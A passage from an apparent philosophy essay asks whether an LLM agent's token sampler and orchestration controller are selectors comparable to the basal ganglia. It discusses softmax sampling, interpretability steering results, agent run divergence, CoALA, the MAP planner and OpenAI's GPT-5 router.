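A defender could revise line 3 to say that the basal ganglia count as part of the agent because they select according to the animal's own needs and experience, in constant exchange with the rest of its brain, and have no goals of their own. This version excludes the coin, the parent, the traffic light and the company's implant, and it fits the patients who lost the link between what they valued and what they did. It also makes line 4 harder to defend, because "in the same way" would have to cover all of these features, and a sampler or controller that only selects would not qualify.

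## The token sampler as a selector

The token sampler is the simplest component to test against the revised line 3. It makes sense to check first whether it selects in the right way and how much depends on what it selects, and then whether it responds to the agent's own needs and experience.

### From scores to one token

Suppose the refund agent is about to name its next step, and only three tokens have a real chance: "look" (the start of a command to look up the account), "ask" and "escalate". The network gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. A greedy sampler takes the token with the highest logit, so it always picks "look".

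Other samplers first turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where *z*_i is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "look" gets 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, and a higher one narrows them:

| Temperature | "look" | "ask" | "escalate" |
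|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows add up to slightly more than one because of rounding.) A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding.

The sampler then lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generates a number in that range. At a temperature of 1, "look" covers the line up to 0.67, "ask" runs from there to 0.91, and "escalate" covers the rest. If the number is 0.80, the sampler picks "ask". At a temperature of 0.5, "look" extends to 0.87, so the sampler picks "look" for the same number. A deterministic algorithm generates these numbers, so they only seem random. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a second run with the same model, context, settings and generator state produces the same tokens, provided the network's arithmetic also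 gives the same results.

A real vocabulary has a long tail of unsuitable tokens. If 50,000 of them each had a probability of 0.000002, a plain random draw would land on one of them about one time in ten. Top-p sampling removes this tail. It keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities before the draw. With *p* at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "look" falls short of the threshold, but "look" and "ask" together reach 0.91, so the sampler drops "escalate" and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 2, the first two reach only 0.81, so all three stay in. Top-k sampling is cruder and keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, regardless of how the probabilities are distributed.

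### The same formula in models of animal choice

Models of how animals learn from reward, known as reinforcement-learning models, also often use the softmax to convert the learned values of actions into probabilities of choosing them. At a temperature of 1, a rat that had learned values of 2, 1 and 0 for three levers would press them in the same proportions as the sampler picks its three tokens. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit model, as Hydari and Iqbal note, and use it to model choices such as which product a customer buys.

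For the rat, temperature describes how often it tries a lever that seems worse. Trying that lever can be useful because it may have improved since the last attempt. Some models link temperature to the background level of dopamine, so that more dopamine makes the animal keep more closely to the best option. If they are right, raising the animal's dopamine is roughly like lowering the sampler's temperature setting. But the relationship may not be that simple. In the robot that Prescott and colleagues built, too much simulated dopamine let the losing programs interfere with the winner.

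A formula that fits an animal's choices may not describe anything in its brain. For example, a circuit could add random noise to each lever's value and choose the lever with the largest total, without ever computing a probability. If the noise follows a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution, the circuit chooses each lever exactly as often as the softmax predicts. Someone who saw only the lever presses could not distinguish this circuit from one that computed the probabilities and then drew from them.

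Bogacz and Gurney's model has a softmax inside the circuit, but it compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.9 and the most probable option had a probability of 0.67, the animal would wait for more evidence. The sampler would pick immediately, and a third of the time it would pick a different option. The shared formula is therefore weak evidence for line 4.

### How the sampler compares with a central selector

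The sampler meets several of the requirements that Redgrave and colleagues set for a selector. Logits put every candidate on one scale. Like the robot's simulated basal ganglia, the sampler needs only numbers and no information about what the candidates mean. It outputs exactly one token, so the losing tokens can't distort the result, whereas the robot's half-open gates sometimes blended two behaviours. Under greedy choice, the token with the highest logit is always chosen, even if its lead is tiny.

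Logits may not measure the same thing as salience, which reflects how urgently an animal needs to do something. A logit reflects how well a token fits as the next piece of text, though further training can adjust it to favour tokens that lead to good results. It may correspond to salience when the token names an action, but in the middle of a word a high logit mostly reflects spelling.

The sampler keeps no record of what it picked before, so persistence comes from outside it. Once it has picked "look", the software adds that token to the context, and the network then gives "up" a very high score. This resembles the loop through the thalamus and cortex in the extended basal ganglia model. The software loop can also cause too much persistence. With greedy sampling, a model tends to repeat itself, which is one reason engineers use random draws.

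Another difference is that the candidates in the selection problem come from separate systems, such as one for feeding and one for escape, while a language model's candidates all come from one calculation. The network condenses the context into a single list of numbers and compares it with a stored list for each token, and the logit measures how well the two match. The network scores both "look" and "escalate", which compete for the same place in the text, in this way.

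The clearest mismatch is that the sampler can't delay a choice. If all three logits were equal, each token would have a probability of a third, and the sampler would still pick one immediately. A system that contains a sampler can delay in a looser sense, by producing tokens such as "let me check the policy first" before it commits to a refund. But the network has to give those tokens high scores, and the sampler picks them the same way as any others.

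A token sampler is still a selector in the basic sense, since it chooses which of several competing candidates controls a shared output. Greedy samplers come closest to the central switch that Redgrave and colleagues describe, because they always choose the best-supported candidate. They also do the least, since they only find the largest number in a list.

### How much the network leaves open

With a greedy sampler, the logits fix the result unless there is a tie. With a random draw, how much the sampler settles depends on how widely the network spreads the probability. Entropy measures this spread:

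H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

The entropy is zero when one token is certain, and 0.83 for "look", "ask" and "escalate" at a temperature of 1. With only two candidates and an entropy of 0.01, the leading one has a probability of about 99.9%.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced while working on problems from a mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 for about half of the tokens, which means that one option had almost all the probability and the sampler had little effect on the outcome. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy were often words that change the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

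Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens forks, and they varied the temperature separately at the forks and at the other tokens. Lowering it at the forks hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks worked far better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense. So the random draw seems to help where the network gives several tokens a substantial probability, and to do harm where one token is much more likely than the rest.

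But high entropy doesn't prove that a token matters. A model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities and reach the same answer either way. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how token choices affect the final answer. They had GPT-3.5 respond to a question. Then, at each token in the response, they substituted other likely tokens and sampled many continuations from each. This shows how the probability of each final answer changes from one token to the next.

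In many responses, the chances of each answer stayed steady for a long time and then changed suddenly. For one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, after which almost every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forks were in obvious places, such as a choice between the years 2021 and 2024 in a question about the British head of state. Others were at punctuation marks, or between "that" and "who". *Forking Fast* (2026), which is about running the same analysis with less compute, describes a similar pattern of long stable stretches and abrupt changes.

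At a fork, the network and the sampler both influence which way the text goes. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from school mathematics problems, all with a greedy sampler. In one, a small model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and left the host of the birthday party out of the count. When the researchers weakened the network's general preference for common tokens, "invited" scored higher than the comma, and the model went on to include the host. The network had ranked "invited" second or third before the change, so a random draw might also have led to the right answer. These examples are only illustrations, but they show that a change in the scores can redirect the text while the sampling rule stays the same.

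### Choices that take shape inside the network

If the network settles most of the model's behavior before the sampler acts, the sampler looks less like the basal ganglia and more like the last step in a process. The best evidence that the network does this comes from experiments that change its internal activity and observe what the model does.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models questions with two competing answers. In one prompt, they told the model that the capital of France is New York and then asked what the capital is. The model reasoned in writing before it answered. The researchers looked for internal activity that represented each answer. They call this activity a belief, meaning a state that guides behaviour. Then, at intervals while the model reasoned, they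 strengthened the belief behind the answer it had not given.

The intervention moved the gap between the two answers' logits in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer it was meant to strengthen. Chance alone would do this about half the time. If Paris's logit was 3 higher than New York's and is now 2 higher, that counts as a success, but a greedy sampler would still pick Paris. With only these two candidates and a temperature of 1, a random sampler would pick New York about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

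The result is more convincing because, in a further test, the intervention could also flip the final answer when the researchers kept the written reasoning fixed. The change must then have reached the answer through the network's internal activity, since the sampler could not alter the reasoning.

Models can also settle on a word well before the sampler reaches it. In Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku, activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model began the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Suppressing the activity for "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Researchers also tested 25 poems by inserting activity for a word they had chosen, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method misses some of it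 or because the model sometimes doesn't plan the rhyme.

Decisions to use a tool are closer to what an agent does. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. The classifier could predict with high confidence whether the model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activity towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision. The results near 79% suggest that the decision depends heavily on the model's state at the start. Where the rate was near 7%, either the push missed the relevant activity or much of the decision was made later.

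It is easy to read too much into predictions of this kind, because a network can contain the information that a tool is needed without the model going on to call one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a classifier could also predict whether a model would need a tool, meaning that it would fail the task without one. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had to add a prompting sentence to bring the model's behaviour closer to the information in its network.

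Han (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined responses in which a model mentions a wrong answer before giving the right one. While the small model Qwen3.5-4B worked on such problems, a classifier could identify the answer it was about to mention with a score of 0.97, against 0.23 for a control. For the final answer, the score was 0.22, barely above the control's 0.19. The classifier was picking up the next answer the model would write, not a settled decision. But in the larger Qwen3-8B, on a different set of questions, the final answer was easier to identify than the next mention. Some choices do seem to form early inside the network, but it isn't safe to assume that all do.

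### When one token changes the run

In some cases the network cannot have made the choice beforehand. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers a game in which a language model claims to have thought of a secret number, and the player later asks what it was. If the text up to that point is the same in every game, the network's state is also the same, yet the model may answer 7 in one game and another number in the next. The difference arises when the sampler picks the token. The paper uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating the answer as proof that the model had 7 in mind all along.

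Something similar can happen with more serious choices. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), agents questioned simulated patients and then gave a diagnosis. The researchers kept each run unchanged up to the last step and had the model produce the diagnosis again several times. In a substantial minority of the weaker models' runs, the repeated diagnoses were right about half the time. The researchers chose cases in which the agents had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so the proportion of such runs is probably lower among ordinary cases.

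An early token can matter even more, because everything after it depends on it. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that writes a database query. In one run, the agent selects customers whose status is "active", and in another, it also includes those who are "pending". The queries differ by a few tokens, but the agent may draw different conclusions from the results.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of agents trying to fix real software bugs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Runs on the same bug typically differed within the first 1% of their tokens. For the model DeepSWE-preview at a temperature of 1, the median position of the first difference was the fifth token. With a fuller set of surrounding code, the same model fixed 52.9% of the bugs at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so many of its successes depended on which path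 a run happened to take.

The sampling rule can also affect how well an agent performs. With simpler surrounding code, DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of the bugs at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at a temperature of zero. Another model, Devstral-2, performed almost the same at 0.2 and at zero. Random sampling seems to help some models, but not all, find solutions they would miss by always choosing the most likely token.

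Some of these differences arise without a random draw. In Bjarnason and colleagues' most striking example, two runs had the same first 93 tokens. At the 94th, they diverged: one searched for a particular piece of code, and the other checked the source code more broadly. The first run failed and the second succeeded. The temperature was zero, so the sampler was greedy and drew nothing at random. Small variations in the servers' arithmetic had presumably changed which of two nearly equal logits was higher. The example is good evidence that one token can redirect an agent, but not that the sampler's randomness does so.

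How often this happens depends on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that repeated runs diverged by the second step in about half of the tasks for a Llama model, but in only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. In the more consistent agents, the network may determine more of the outcome and the sampler less, at least for choices of action.

The evidence suggests that the network does most of the selecting, because it rules out nearly every token and sometimes determines an answer or a choice of tool before the text reaches that point. The sampler picks at random from the tokens that remain. This pick usually matters little, but when those tokens lead in different directions, it can determine the outcome of the whole run. The sampler is therefore a poor match for a central selector that resolves strong competing bids.

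### Inside the system but perhaps outside the mind

Even a component that seldom matters could be part of the agent. One objection to counting the sampler is that if a language-model system has a mind, the mind is in the network, and the sampler only uses it. Training a network takes enormous computing power, whereas a programmer can write a sampler in a few lines and replace it in the middle of a reply without changing the network. If someone installed a sampler that always took the third most likely token, the text would become very strange, but it would be odd to conclude that the network's beliefs had changed.

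This is a good reason not to treat every sampled sentence as a direct report of what is happening in the network. It is a weaker reason to exclude the sampler from the agent, because an agent can have parts that are not parts of its mind. The reflex arc is part of the cook even if it plays no role in the cook's thinking. A customer whose refund request goes to the system with the strange sampler is dealing with an agent that behaves differently, whether or not the network has changed.

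Hydari and Iqbal place the sampler inside the agent. They class token sampling as an "intrinsic" source of variability, as opposed to extrinsic sources such as a database that changes between runs or a server that groups requests differently. They also separate the sampler from the network. They consider it imprecise to call a model inherently random, because the same model can run with a greedy sampler or a random one.

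Their classification helps engineers trace why two runs differed. If the sampler caused the difference, fixing the state of the random-number generator should remove it, but no agent setting can stop a live web page from changing. The boundary is sensible for that purpose, and it supports line 5 if "part of" means part of the mechanism. The classification is not meant to show that the sampler's picks are the agent's own choices.

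Keshet denies that they are, partly because nothing in the process of drawing a token weighs alternatives or commits to one of them. Keshet extends the argument to systems that write several lines of reasoning and keep the best. Such a system may keep the most common answer or the one another program scores highest, but Keshet denies that it recognises any answer as supported by better reasons.

Keshet accepts that a choice can be free even if earlier events fully caused it, as long as the agent responds to reasons and regards the act as its own. The objection is therefore not that the system is too predictable to be free. Predictability gives no reason to rank a greedy sampler above a random one, or to rank either below the network that supplies the scores.

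### Chance before and after evaluation

A simpler argument against counting the sampler as part of the agent doesn't depend on Keshet's view of language models. The argument is that an act can't belong to the agent if the last step before it is random, because nothing about the agent explains why that act happened rather than another.

Everyday choices suggest that this is too strong, because an act can belong to an agent even when chance settles the final detail. A shopper who likes two brands of tea equally and grabs one on a whim has still bought the tea. The shopper's tastes explain why it was one of those two brands, and the purchase is the shopper's own even if nothing explains why it was that one and not the other. The same would be true if the shopper had tossed a coin, though the coin would not be part of the shopper, just as it was not part of the two friends choosing a restaurant.

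A draw between "look", "ask" and "escalate" differs somewhat from the choice of tea, because the options were not equally good. At a temperature of 1, the sampler picks "escalate" 9% of the time, even if looking up the account is clearly the better step. A shopper who sometimes bought a tea they disliked would probably call it a slip. Top-p sampling makes such slips rarer by removing the least likely options before the draw, so the sampler acts more like a shopper who chooses only among acceptable brands.

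The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a better place for chance in his 1978 essay *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*. (Libertarians here are people who think free will requires some events to be undetermined.) In Dennett's model, a partly random process brings considerations to mind. The agent dismisses some as irrelevant, weighs the rest and decides. Someone choosing a job might happen to think of the long commute but not of the pension, and would then use their own reasoning to judge how much the commute matters.

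For a single token, the sampler reverses this order. The network first evaluates the candidates by scoring them, and the random draw comes last. Someone who thinks an agent's evaluation must settle the outcome could accept Dennett's model and still deny that the sampled token is the agent's choice.

Over many tokens, the order looks different, because each sampled token affects how the network scores the next ones. Suppose the refund agent writes that the customer is entitled to a refund. It may then write "wait", notice that the purchase was three months ago and drop the idea. Here the random draw has supplied a consideration and later steps have rejected it, much as in Dennett's model. The sampler would then correspond to the process that brings considerations to mind, and the network to the part that weighs them. That role makes sense within an agent, but it differs from the one in line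 1, where the basal ganglia select among proposals that other systems supply.

The later evaluation is also unreliable. In the example from Bigelow and colleagues, the model's answer switched to Mia Sara after one token, and hardly any of the continuations switched back. Dennett's model fits best when the network has the time and ability to reject a bad draw, and worst when the token completes an action. For example, if the sampler completes a refund command and the controller runs it without checking, the money may be gone before the network computes another logit.

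## The orchestration controller as a selector

Once the sampler has completed a piece of text, the orchestration controller takes over. It handles whole actions, such as paying a refund, so it may correspond better than the sampler to whatever settles an animal's choice between feeding and escape. But controllers vary widely in what they do with those actions, and line 4 of the argument may be true of only some of them.

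### One refund request, three controllers

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the £40 back.

The simplest controller is a fixed loop that runs whatever the network outputs, here a call to look up the account and then one to credit the customer with £40. If the output had been a request for a photo of the kettle, the controller would have sent that instead. The choice between paying and asking has already been made when the controller gets the text. *From chat to act*, a paper on AI agents in rheumatology, divides the work in much the same way, with the model as the "decision engine" and the tools carrying out its decisions.

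Developers can also fix the order of steps, so that the program always looks up the account, then checks the policy, then drafts a reply. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* contrasts this kind of orchestration with agentic systems, in which the model controls the sequence. With a fixed order, an engineer chooses the steps when writing the code, so neither the network nor the controller chooses the next step while the program runs.

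Another kind of controller collects several candidate actions and picks one. It might sample the network five times and get "pay £40" three times and "ask for a photo" twice. It then has the network score both options out of ten, and paying gets 6 while asking gets 8. The controller will ask for a photo if its rule is to pick the highest score, but pay if its rule is to follow the majority. The network's suggestions and scores are the same in both cases, so the controller's rule determines which action is taken.

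A router chooses which model answers. Suppose the company has a fast, cheap model and a slower one that reasons at length. The router reads the customer's message and sends it to the slower model, which looks up the account and writes the call to the credit tool. The router chooses before either model has proposed anything, but its choice may still affect the outcome, since the fast model might have asked the customer for a photo.

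### The decision cycle in CoALA

The framework that Sumers and colleagues propose, known as CoALA, is mainly about controllers that can compare candidates. In CoALA, a language agent has memories, a set of possible actions and a decision procedure. Some actions are external, such as calling a tool or moving a robot. Others are internal, such as retrieving a memory, reasoning with the language model or storing something for later. The decision procedure is the agent's main program, and it runs in cycles:

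1. It proposes one or more actions, usually by sampling them from the language model.
2. If there are several, it gives each a value, using fixed rules, a learned function or the language model's own reasoning.
3. It selects an action by taking the highest value, by a random draw weighted by value, or by a vote. It can also reject all the candidates and go back to the first step.
4. It executes the selected action, observes the result and starts again.

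Because this cycle can reject every option, it resembles the basal ganglia more than the token sampler does. If the refund program requires a score of at least 9, paying and asking for a photo both score too low, so the program does neither and looks for another idea. In Bogacz and Gurney's model, an animal likewise does nothing until one action passes a threshold. But the animal waits for more evidence about the same actions, while the program may look for new ones.

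Many agents use only part of the cycle. Of the five early agents that Sumers and colleagues compare, only Tree of Thoughts, which searches through possible lines of reasoning, proposes, evaluates and selects. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, generates one action and executes it, so its controller is a fixed loop. SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot, starts from a fixed list of 551 skills, such as finding an apple. It scores each skill by combining the language model's rating of how useful the skill would be for the user's request with a learned estimate of whether the robot can do it in its current situation. The language model therefore helps to evaluate actions but doesn't propose them.

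### What a definition can settle

Line 5 is true of controllers by definition in CoALA, because Sumers and colleagues count an agent's code as part of its procedural memory, its knowledge of how to do things. Some of this knowledge is implicit in the network's weights, and some is explicit in the code, including the code for the decision procedure.

A definition of this kind settles how people will use a term. CoALA's definition helps researchers compare agents, but it doesn't show that controllers are part of the agent for the same reason that the basal ganglia are part of the animal.

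It even suggests that the reasons differ, because a controller doesn't have to select anything to count as part of the agent. ReAct's loop never compares candidates, but its code is procedural memory just as much as the code in Tree of Thoughts. The code that fills in a prompt template also counts, roughly as the retina is part of the animal even though it doesn't select the animal's actions.

When it is unclear what belongs to an agent, Sumers and colleagues suggest looking at controllability and coupling. The live Wikipedia site is outside the agent because other people can change it without warning, but an offline copy that only the agent can edit could count as internal memory. A prompt that proposes actions and a prompt that evaluates them belong to one agent if they are designed to work together and depend on each other. If each is useful alone, it may be better to treat them as two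 agents.

By this test, a controller written around the refund agent's own prompts and tools is probably part of that agent. A general-purpose router that serves dozens of unrelated products is a weaker candidate. But Sumers and colleagues let engineers choose any framing that is consistent and useful. This is sensible advice for building software, but it makes CoALA weak evidence for line 5, since an engineer could just as consistently draw the boundary around the network alone.

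### From production rules to language models

CoALA takes its cycle from older programs called production systems, which consist of rules with a condition and an action. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. A system with thousands of rules needs a way to choose when several apply at once. In Soar, a long-running computer model of human cognition, one set of rules proposes and ranks possible actions, and the program carries out the best one. If two actions tie, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the tie, whereas a token sampler would pick one.

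ACT-R, another such model, has a procedural module that compares its rules with the current contents of working memory and picks one rule at a time. Its developers assign this module to the basal ganglia. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (Ororbia and Kelly, 2021) describes a model based on what ACT-R, Soar and Sigma have in common. It too has a procedural module, which evaluates possible actions and controls the flow of information. The paper cites an analysis of brain scans from 200 people doing seven tasks, in which patterns of activity across regions were consistent with the model. This supports the general arrangement of the modules, but it is only indirect evidence that the basal ganglia pick rules.

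When a language model takes this module's place in an agent program, the context serves as its working memory, and the controller is more like the connections that carry information between modules. Under this mapping, line 4 does not hold for the controller.

Sumers and colleagues' comparison of production rules to language models fits this mapping. A production rule replaces one string of symbols with another, and a language model extends a string in one of many possible ways. Each possible continuation is therefore like a rule that could apply. The network supplies these rules, and its weights determine how strongly to favour each one.

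However, the mapping combines two jobs that ACT-R separates. In ACT-R, the rules specify what the system could do, and the procedural module picks one rule. A language model does both jobs, recalls facts and reasons about them, so it seems to replace much of the cortex as well as the basal ganglia. The mapping also works less well for a program that generates several candidates, because the network's output is then only a suggestion.

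Ororbia and Kelly divide the roles differently in their design. Their simulated basal ganglia suppress activity in one part of the sensory cortex while letting another part process the input, and a simulated motor cortex selects the action. They presented this design as a proposal to test, starting with simple games such as rock-paper-scissors. If the design is right, the basal ganglia are more like code that selects what goes into the context than code that selects an action.

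### A brain model in which the basal ganglia approve or withhold

The brain model in Naoya Arakawa's *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop* also has the cortex choose the action. The simulated cortex uses a small neural network to predict an action from what the system observes. It sometimes replaces this prediction with a random action, but less often as the predictions improve. It then picks the strongest candidate in a winner-take-all step. The simulated basal ganglia receive the observation and the winning action, and output either Go or NoGo.

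Arakawa tested the model on a very simple task with four cues and two actions, each correct for two of the cues. A correct action earned a reward after a short delay, and a wrong one incurred a penalty of 0.7 points. Early on, the cortex often proposed the wrong action, and the basal ganglia learned from the rewards and penalties when to withhold it. The cortex learned to predict the actions that had gone ahead. The penalty was essential because without it the basal ganglia could output Go every time and earn occasional rewards without losing points.

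Arakawa gives several reasons for putting the choice of action in the cortex. The basal ganglia seem to control when a movement starts. The thalamic cells they inhibit connect to fairly wide areas of cortex, which may be too imprecise to pick out one action. In humans, the output nucleus of the basal ganglia has only around 100,000 neurons, while the cortex has around 100 million minicolumns (small columns of cells). It is unclear whether each minicolumn represents an action, so this comparison may not mean much.

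The test shows that this division of labour can work, but not that brains use it. The model treats the basal ganglia as a single learning program with no internal circuitry, and it leaves out the thalamus. Arakawa acknowledges that there is no evidence for the three-part division of the simulated cortex. Another problem is the evidence that stimulating the basal ganglia changes which option animals choose, although a circuit that vetoed one option more often than another could have the same effect.

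The closest software counterpart is a permission check. In the refund case, the network might propose paying £40, and the controller would then allow or block the payment. A person may also do the check. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the ChatGPT Work agent always asks users to confirm consequential actions such as payments.

A permission check considers one proposal at a time, so strictly speaking it is not a selector. But repeated checks can add up to a selection. If the controller blocks the payment, then blocks a proposal to escalate the case, and finally allows a request for a photo, its vetoes have helped determine which of the three actions took place. The order of the proposals also matters, because the controller would have allowed the photo request immediately if the network had proposed it first.

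### How much control structure adds

The Modular Agentic Planner, or MAP, combines checks with a comparison of candidates, and tests of it give some idea of what each contributes. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built it from six modules. Each is the same language model, in most tests GPT-4, with a different prompt:

- The TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal.
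- The Actor proposes actions.
- The Monitor rejects actions that break the rules and explains the problem to the Actor, which tries again.
- The Predictor works out what situation each action would lead to.
- The Evaluator estimates how many steps would then remain.
- The Orchestrator decides whether the system has reached the goal or subgoal.

(Despite its name, the Orchestrator is not the orchestration controller. The controller is the ordinary code that calls all six modules.)

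In its usual setting, MAP considers two actions and then two further actions after each, so it compares four possible futures. Suppose the first action could leave five or three steps to go, and the second would leave four either way. The code compares the best future for each action, three steps against four, and picks the first action. If the best futures are equally good, it picks at random. The code that selects among these proposals is separate from the language model.

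Mondal and colleagues tested MAP on several kinds of planning problem. One was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. It used numbers and lists so that GPT-4 could not rely on descriptions of the original puzzle. In other tests, the model had to find routes through connected rooms, plan deliveries by truck and plane, or rearrange blocks whose names and moves had been disguised. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, using averages for methods that the researchers ran more than once:

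| Task | GPT-4 alone | Best other method | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Shortest route, four steps | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Route to the larger reward | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| Same, after a door closes | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Same, after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Deliveries | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Disguised blocks | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

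The other methods included showing GPT-4 worked examples, having several copies debate, and Tree of Thoughts. MAP did best on every task in the table except the one where the rewards changed. On general-knowledge questions that need several steps of reasoning, it scored 87.7%, only slightly above the 84.7% GPT-4 scored by reasoning step by step.

To find out which parts mattered, Mondal and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the three-disk Tower of Hanoi test:

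| Version | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAP | 74% | 0% |
| Without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Without the search through possible futures | 32% | 0% |
| Without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

Removing the Monitor lowered performance the most, so on this puzzle checking each proposal was at least as important as comparing proposals. Tree of Thoughts also searches through alternatives, but it solved only 6% of the same problems on average. In the tests with deliveries and disguised blocks, MAP ran without search because search would have taken too much computation. It still did better than the other methods, and that advantage can't have come from comparing possible futures.

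The drop from 74% to 32% without search shows that comparing possible futures helps, but the language model does most of this comparison by proposing the moves, predicting their results and estimating the steps remaining. The controller only picks the best of four estimates. The researchers didn't test a version that kept the estimates but changed the rule for picking among them, which would have better shown how much the final selection matters.

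Control structure can partly make up for a weaker network. With the smaller model Llama3-70B, MAP solved 50% of the three-disk problems, slightly more than GPT-4 did with worked examples. A stronger network may also need less control structure. Sumers and colleagues imagine a future model that lists the possible actions, then simulates and evaluates each one, perhaps without writing anything down. The network would then do the selecting, and a fixed loop would be enough. MAP's results come from models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about how much a separate selector would add to a current agent.

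Mondal and colleagues compare their modules to parts of the prefrontal cortex. They liken the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflict, and the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex. In this comparison, they don't mention the basal ganglia or match any brain region to the code that picks the best action.

### What happened to the GPT-5 router

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. Hundreds of millions of people used this system, which looked like a single model. The router chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models themselves, which responses they preferred,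 and whether answers were correct. The company planned to combine the system's abilities into a single model.

Fortune (2025) reported complaints about GPT-5's poor performance, which many people blamed on the router. It also noted that users had assumed GPT-5 was one model. OpenAI soon added a menu with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). The router also had a safety role. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it sent conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models until an update in October 2025 let the fast model handle them equally well.

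OpenAI then removed the router in stages. In December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users of the free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model and made the fast model their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points to users' expectation that faster is better. By spring 2026, automatic switching was an option in a settings menu, according to The Decoder. In August, OpenAI made the fast and slow modes more alike, so that asking for more effort would feel less like changing modes. On 14 September 2026, it ended automatic switching to reasoning for its Plus and Pro plans too, except for safety purposes.

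Similar choices still happen elsewhere in ChatGPT. Since September 2026, its voice mode has been able to call another model to search or to answer harder questions. Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, will choose the best model for each task and may use several. A dot's own language model might make that choice, or the dot might contain a router, a separate program that makes it.

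The GPT-5 router's history shows how easily this kind of selection can move elsewhere. At first the router chose between fast answers and slow reasoning. Later, users made that choice with a menu or slider. In October 2026, OpenAI made the default model depend on the subscription, with one version of GPT-6 for most paid plans and another for free users. The user and the subscription now each help determine what the router used to determine, but few people would call either one part of the AI agent.

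Like the basal ganglia, and unlike a token sampler, a router chooses among separate systems that compete to control one output. In the robot that Prescott and colleagues built, the simulated basal ganglia determined which of several programs controlled the wheels. But each of those programs proposed a movement and calculated its own salience. GPT-5's models made no proposals before the router chose, so the router had to estimate from the conversation which model would do better.

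### Which controllers select among proposals

| Controller | What it receives | What it settles | Does it select among proposed actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loop | One action | How to carry it out | No |
| Loop with a permission check | One action at a time | Whether it goes ahead | Only through repeated vetoes |
| Program that compares candidates | Several actions, often with scores | Which one goes ahead | Yes |
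| Router | A request | Which model answers | No, unless the models submit proposals first |

Line 4 is false of a plain fixed loop, which carries out what the network has already chosen. It is closest to true of a program that compares candidates. Like Redgrave and colleagues' central selector, such a program can put actions on one scale, pick a single winner and hold them all back if none is good enough. As with the token sampler, though, the candidates and their scores often come from one network rather than from separate systems.

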